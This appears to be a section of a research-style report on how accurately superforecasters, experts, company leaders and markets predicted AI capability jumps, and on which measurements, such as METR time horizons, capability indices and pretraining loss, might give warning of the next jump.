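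A market with insiders can be accurate even if nobody in it is good at forecasting. Suppose a market gives 100 possible surprises a 10% chance each, and ten of them happen. A month ahead, its average Brier score is 0.09. On the last day, insiders push five of the ten that will happen up to 90%, and the score improves to 0.05, though nobody has reasoned better about the public evidence. If researchers use only last-day prices, they will mistake the leak for skill and expect similar accuracy for pandemics or financial crashes, where there may be no secret decision to leak.

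A bet based on inside information can still warn other people if it moves the price enough. The Nobel market gave a clear signal a few hours ahead, but the bet on Maduro did not, because the trader could buy at prices that implied a chance below 10%, and few observers would have prepared for a raid on odds that low. A careful insider has reason to trade slowly, since a sudden jump in the price makes further shares more expensive and attracts investigators. In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors charged an army reservist and a civilian with using secret information to bet on military operations. If such cases deter insiders, these prices will depend more on public evidence.

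## Who foresaw large jumps in AI ability?

No group of forecasters did well on the largest recent jumps in AI ability. AI specialists often expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but most people in both groups greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. Leaders of AI companies came closer on timing, though several promised breakthroughs that did not arrive by the dates they gave.

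Many of these forecasts are easy to check because they are about scores on benchmarks, which are sets of problems used to test AI systems. Forecasting what better-scoring systems will change outside the test is a different problem, and people who were good at one kind of forecasting were not always good at the other.

### Gold medals and green hydrogen

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. This was one of 172 questions in the tournament where superforecasters and experts later proved about equally accurate overall. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The percentages are the probabilities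 each group gave beforehand to what happened, and the experts are specialists in the relevant field.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
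| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, but they still thought the gold medal very unlikely. Their Brier score for it was 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The four results shouldn't count as separate successes, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused all four.

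The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on green technology. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. One explanation is that people tend to be optimistic about their own field. Another is that the AI experts, who were different people from the climate experts, knew something useful.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. These comparisons cover all the questions, including many about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so they don't show that extending a trend would have predicted the gold medal.

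Forecasters on Metaculus had similarly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in an earlier tournament with prize money, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a US charitable funder.

### A virology test and a real laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most of them thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on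 questions in their own specialities.

Part of this mistake was probably about what AI could already do. AI matched the virologists within months of the survey, so the best models must have been improving quickly or already close when the forecasters answered. The forecasters would have learned more from trying the test on the newest models than from a theory about AI's future.

The error matters because the same experts thought such an AI would make a human-caused epidemic more likely. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of one with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By their reasoning, governments had about five years less to prepare than the experts had thought.

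A later study found the opposite error. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

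| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The small difference between the two groups of novices could easily be due to chance. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, mainly because they badly overestimated what beginners could do without AI. Perhaps people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. The biosecurity experts came in between. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small.

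Forecasts about AI and virology were too low for a written test and too high for laboratory work, although both involved models released in the same year. Someone who simply believed in fast AI progress would have forecast the test results well and the laboratory results badly.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying computer scientists, economists, other AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping what these groups believe about AI and why. Most of its questions have deadlines of 2030 or later, but a few forecasts have already proved too low.

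Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. It therefore reached the score forecast for 2030 by solving about three more problems than the median expert expected for 2026.

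Something similar happened with the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in the time it would take a skilled person, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

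The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over nine months, experts and superforecasters both came to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040. The superforecasters, who had expected less to begin with, moved about twice as far. They also became more optimistic than the experts about when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

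More recent surveys can't yet help rank forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth survey, which was about dangers such as catastrophes and cybercrime. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which was about possible benefits, including longer lives and greater wealth.

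*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the institute described one of the panel's results as the probability of "rapid" AI progress, when the question had asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid". Someone who is sure that 20% of them will choose it should answer 20%, even if she thinks rapid progress is almost impossible.

### Mathematics in 2026

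The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose hardest part is Tier 4. The best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Bettors on Manifold, a play-money site, did not expect this even a few months ahead. In February 2026 they gave a 4% chance that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 would reach 90% by the end of the year (Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). In a copy of the same market from May, when the best models had solved 20 of 48 problems, the chance was still 4%, and the chance of at least 80% was 16%. By June, bettors in a second market put the chance of 80% or more at 98.9% (Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*). Such a large change in a few weeks probably came from a published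 result, not better reasoning. The February forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92 on the 90% question. No published comparison of Tier 4 forecasts by superforecasters, experts and journalists seems to exist.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve one of these problems, but no scored forecast about an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in particular is known.

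| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | About 27 years away, or 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | Close to solving one, within "a year or year and a half" |
| President of the Clay Mathematics Institute | June 2025 | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about them |
| Expert panel | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

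The 2023 forecast comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the figure. The next survey had over 1,000 respondents who had published at leading conferences, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The researchers' forecast date thus moved four years further into the future after a year of rapid progress, though different people answered each survey. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel, had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

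Hassabis was nearly right about the timing but wrong about who would solve the problem. The problem he meant concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI, a rival of his company, published a solution in September 2026, about two months after the 18 months he had predicted.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the panellists' written reasons. Those who gave high probabilities pointed to the Olympiad medals, rising FrontierMath scores and Hassabis's statement. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers. Sceptics replied that the Olympiad tests bright teenagers on problems that known techniques can solve in an afternoon. They thought the Millennium problems needed new concepts, which the existing kind of AI could not produce.

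The sceptics also used a base rate. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or about 4% a year for the whole set. If that pace had continued after September 2025, the chance of another solution would have been about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, close to the experts' medians of 10% and 20%. Whether or not they calculated it this way, most of the experts expected AI to speed up progress only a little before 2030. The most optimistic quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, so some forecasts were much better than the median.

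Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the prize rules. These require at least two years to pass after a solution is published, and many sceptics argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. It would be unfair to score all the low forecasts as judgments of AI's mathematical ability.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called it "pure fantasy".

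### A survey of people who follow AI closely

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. They were not typical, as nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

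| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (before Tier 4 existed) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
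| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Two starting figures mean that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open.)

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks and were slightly too optimistic about software. On Cybench, some whose forecasts were too low had argued that the tasks were hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others forecast too low because they reasoned about companies' intent, expecting them to hide high scores since skill at hacking would invite scrutiny.

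The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date. $6.4 billion would have been closer, though tripling even that gives only $19.2 billion. The respondents' ranges were also too narrow. Each respondent could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it.

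Forecasters expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did. They also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". They put it at 30%, and it happened. They gave a 60% chance to a similar increase for hacking and 65% to one for AI acting on its own, and both happened.

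AI enthusiasts overestimated how much people would worry but underestimated how much customers would pay, so the common view that they overestimate AI's practical effects is only partly right.

The results of the same survey for 2026 won't be final until the year ends, but revenue is again ahead of other forecasts. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or national output by now.

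### Dates that came too early

In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not do so by 1985, and forecasters who remembered his prediction had good reason to discount later announcements that general AI was close.

Forecasts about self-driving cars failed over shorter periods. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Both forecasts were wrong, even though Musk knew more about his company's product than almost any outsider. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

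Driving also shows why a good demonstration can mislead. A car that handles 99.9% of journeys without help would have an excellent benchmark score, but a fleet of them making 100,000 journeys a day would need rescuing 100 times a day, perhaps in dangerous places. Fixing the last 0.1% may take longer than all the earlier work.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. A program that reads scans more accurately than a doctor replaces only part of the job, because radiologists also examine patients, advise colleagues and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton knew far more about the technology than most doctors did, but his forecast also depended on how hospitals work.

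The website AI Forecast Ledger grades well-known predictions about AI in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five of 11, with one hit, the Olympiad gold medal, and four misses. Hinton's prediction was one of the misses. In the other three, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks "the loudest" predictions, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence of how well ordinary AI researchers predict.

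Those researchers have predicted some AI advances too early and others too late. In a 2016 survey, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the overall pace they had predicted "just right". By then AI could write high-school essays but could not fold laundry. An overall verdict like this can hide large errors that cancel out. The same profession then predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in the 2050s.

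No study appears to have scored forecasts about self-driving cars or radiologists by the forecaster's profession. The famous failed forecasts show that experts and company leaders can expect changes much too soon, but not how often they do.

### How should we grade people inside AI companies?

Todd judges AI company leaders much more favorably than the Ledger does. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic over the 18 months before October 2026. His rule of thumb is that events they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

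The two can be reconciled, because the Ledger records whether something happened by the stated date, while Todd measures how far off the date was. Suppose a company leader says an AI will do something by December 2025, a researcher says 2054, and it happens in September 2026. The Ledger would record a miss for the leader, who was wrong by nine months. The researcher was wrong by 28 years, but nobody will grade that forecast as a failure until long after people have forgotten it, if at all.

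For a government deciding when to prepare, the leader's forecast would have been far more useful. Musk's promises about robotaxis and Hinton's about radiologists fail even by Todd's more lenient standard, because they were off by years, not months. Todd's judgment also covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and he has a stake in how the record looks because he argued publicly in March 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030. He does list his own errors, and in most of them he predicted slower progress than occurred.

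Company leaders can have an advantage in forecasting because they know about models they have not yet released. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores made before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30% too low, while those made afterwards were about 10% too high. OpenAI's staff knew o3's result before anyone else, so for a while they could have made better forecasts than outsiders without being more skilled.

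Leaders of AI companies can also help make their predictions come true. When Hassabis said DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem, the company was working on one with a team of mathematicians. That work supported his prediction, much as military preparations support a prediction of war, because assigning expensive people to one problem makes little sense unless the company thinks it can succeed. A general promise that AI will soon be smarter than everyone has no such evidence behind it. Leaders also raise money from investors, who like to hear that success is near, so outsiders have reason to trust a prediction about a specific research goal more than a sweeping one.

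### Measurement, inside knowledge or optimism?

Optimism alone doesn't explain who did well in the AI Digest survey. Those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. But almost everyone surveyed expected fast progress by ordinary standards, so the results don't show how a true sceptic would have done.

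The staff of the AI Futures Project are harder to judge. They wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress published in April 2025, so they were optimistic about AI's abilities. Of the three whose names are public, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 in the survey, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st (AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). They did particularly well on Cybench, where most people's forecasts were too low, and on public concern, where most were too high. Their worst forecasts overestimated progress, in software for Vollmer and in AI research tasks for the other two. Optimism alone would not have put them ahead of the crowd on public concern, where expecting less change was right.

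The project has also graded its own scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that speed, something the scenario placed a year away takes about 13 to 17 months. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

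Following measurements helped, but forecasters had to decide which trend to follow. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. By August he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, exactly what the AI Digest respondents had forecast months earlier.

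The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* People who extended the trend in test scores had long expected it to happen in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity on the institute's own benchmark, so Cowen and the trend-followers were much closer than Silver. Their predictions were not fully confirmed, though, because professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked humans and bots individually that summer.

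Silver is one of the world's best-known forecasters, but knowing a field well does not guarantee a good forecast of when a machine will enter it. De Neufville had doubted AI forecasters because language models didn't seem good at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. He gave up that view after the models began solving important open problems in mathematics. The superforecasters' collective view is less clear. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects to the institute's description of them as "bullish" about AI beating their benchmark.

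Silver, Cowen and Marcus are just three commentators who happened to be quotable, and nobody appears to have scored the AI predictions of journalists or commentators as a group. Most reporters who wrote in 2025 that AI progress was slowing, or that a breakthrough was imminent, probably gave neither a number nor a date.

The existing records cover only a few years, and AI improved unusually fast in most of them. In such a period, a forecaster who always expects more progress than her colleagues will look skilled even if she ignores the evidence. The laboratory trial is one of the few scored cases where AI did less than people expected. The superforecasters, who had given the gold medal the lowest chance, came closest to the trial's result.

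## What should one measure to be warned of the next AI jump?

A company can't order an AI breakthrough the way a government can order an invasion. Its leaders decide how much to spend, which models to train and whether to release them, but what a training run produces also depends on facts about computers and learning that nobody chose. A forecaster of a new AI ability therefore has to judge whether anyone can build it yet, whether someone will, and whether outsiders will know.

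The chance that an AI ability exists can be much higher than the chance that the public has seen it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an ability will be within reach by next summer, an 80% chance that some company will then build it by that date, and a 50% chance that the company will also make it public by then. The chance that the ability exists by next summer is 48% (0.6 × 0.8), and the chance that the public sees it by then is 24% (0.48 × 0.5). An official worried about cyberattacks needs the 48% figure, while someone waiting for a product needs the 24%.

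### How common are technological jumps?

One way to measure a capability jump is to count the years of earlier progress it equals. If the best score on a test has been rising by 5 points a year and suddenly rises by 40, that is an eight-year jump. The research group AI Impacts used this method in a survey of technological history, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It also subtracted the time that had passed, so a 40-point rise spread over a year would count as seven years.

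Researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. In 12, a jump of a century or more was also a clear break with an established trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, raised the energy explosives released for their weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally. A second survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and its author guessed that about four would prove large and clear on closer inspection.

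The AI trends in the survey were unremarkable. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't jump that far in 2012 either, when the program AlexNet made neural networks popular, though the researchers had only two years of competition results to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* rates the default chance of a large jump as quite low, and finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, but not decisively so.

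The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing by a steady percentage, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up. A new test has no earlier trend to extend, so this method cannot measure the rapid rise on FrontierMath Tier 4.

### How long a task can a model complete?

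METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives each model six attempts at each task and fits a curve of this form:

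chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time) and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1, the model completes a two-hour task 80% of the time, because 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and models usually finish much faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

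In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was seven months. The table shows how much the doubling time changes a forecast that starts from one working week.

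| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 11 times | 11 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64 times | 64 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | About 100 times | 100 working weeks |

Even people who study these trends closely have been too cautious. When the record horizon was about five hours, METR's Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and came out two and a half months after the record holder. The November reading of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

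*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, had already found growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing power. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

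A single measurement can be very uncertain. Understanding AI noted that METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, which is consistent with either no progress since the previous model or a thirteenfold rise in ten weeks. A forecaster who treated the middle estimate as exact could have wrongly announced a jump or missed a real one.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of a sudden rise in the horizon can come from models crossing this easier range.

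A ten-year jump would be far too high a threshold for an alarm. If the horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. Even one extra year of progress would multiply the horizon by eight.

### One scale from many tests

Any single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and it can't compare models that all score zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine scores from many tests, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

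The pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the best score on the index began rising about twice as fast in the middle or second half of 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at that time. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025.

Such a change could have at least two causes, which imply different forecasts. If Anthropic was adopting the same training method later, its scores may keep rising along a new, steeper line. If its own AI was speeding up the research, each better model could speed up work on the next, and the line may keep getting steeper. The index alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

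It may also describe some abilities better than others. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November tests included work that needs judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone worried about a jump in AI's ability to choose research directions should watch tasks like this one, even if coding scores are rising quickly.

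### A measure taken during training

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict the next piece of a text. The model's pretraining loss is its average penalty for those predictions on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Metaculus uses the same logarithmic score for its forecasters, who predict events such as wars instead of words and code. Developers can measure the loss before the model becomes a product.

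In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

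Nine months at the faster rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' method, that is a jump of about four and a half years. It would be too small to count in the historical survey, but it came in the year AI began solving famous mathematical problems.

But pretraining loss would have given no warning of the previous big change. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through training done after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149.

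Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much it leaves out. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download and found that, at the same loss, newer ones were still better than older ones. This improvement was about 52% as fast as the overall improvement in the best downloadable reasoning models. If closed models behave the same way, a forecaster who watched only the loss might miss around half of the progress.

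The reason for the sudden fall in 2026 is also disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the fall was a burst of catching up, which could end. The broad capability indices did not show the same sudden change, and METR researchers have suggested this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

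Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the 2026 rate, but would take nearly three years at the earlier rate. His forecast is public, but "transformative" is too vague to score.

### Why steady progress can give sudden results

A pass mark can make a small improvement look like a jump. At the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's system finished one point short of a gold medal. Anyone who counted only gold medals saw no success that year and a breakthrough the next, even though the 2024 score already showed how close the system was.

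Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. If a model must get 20 steps right in a row and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing is its success rate on one step raised to the 20th power.

| Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A modest-looking improvement, from 90% to 99% on each step, turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. A forecaster should therefore record how far models get before they fail, as well as how often they finish. Models that detect and correct their own mistakes will do better than the table shows.

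Researchers argued about such effects in 2022 and 2023, after some had reported "emergent" abilities that small language models lacked entirely and larger ones suddenly had. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these were a mirage created by all-or-nothing scoring. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts the arithmetic but points out that many real tasks are all-or-nothing. If one wrong step ruins a proof, partial credit doesn't make it useful. The steps may also be impossible to identify until someone has solved the task.

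Later work found that scoring only partly explained the jumps. Du (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on the same data and found that those with the same pretraining loss performed equally well. On some tasks, the models did no better than random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made average performance easier to predict. Fithian's revised time horizons did better than METR's method at predicting results he had left out of the calculation. But a forecaster who can predict the average may still not know which ability will come next. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

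New training methods are even harder to forecast, because they can change how a familiar measurement relates to what models can do. A forecaster who knew in early 2024 exactly how loss related to mathematical ability would still have misjudged the first reasoning models. The best available warning is probably an early result showing that a new method works on small models, but companies have commercial reasons to keep such results secret.

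### What outside tests miss

Tests can run out of hard questions just when a warning matters most. In May 2026 METR added a notice that time horizons measured above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When a model fails only a few tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the result more. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less (METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026)).

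Weak testing can also understate what a model can do. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and a computer can check the answers. A single attempt will probably fail, but 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one solution (1 − 0.9³⁰). AI companies can run far more attempts than most outsiders. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that they run their AI with about 10,000 times as much computing power. METR checks whether each model had a large enough computing budget in its tests, but its published horizons cannot show what a company could achieve with a vastly larger one.

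The largest blind spot is unreleased models. METR publishes horizons only for public models and says its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones. In the autumn of 2026, it got unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz observes that a single jump followed by a return to the old pace could explain the results for public models, but that the internal models make the acceleration clear.

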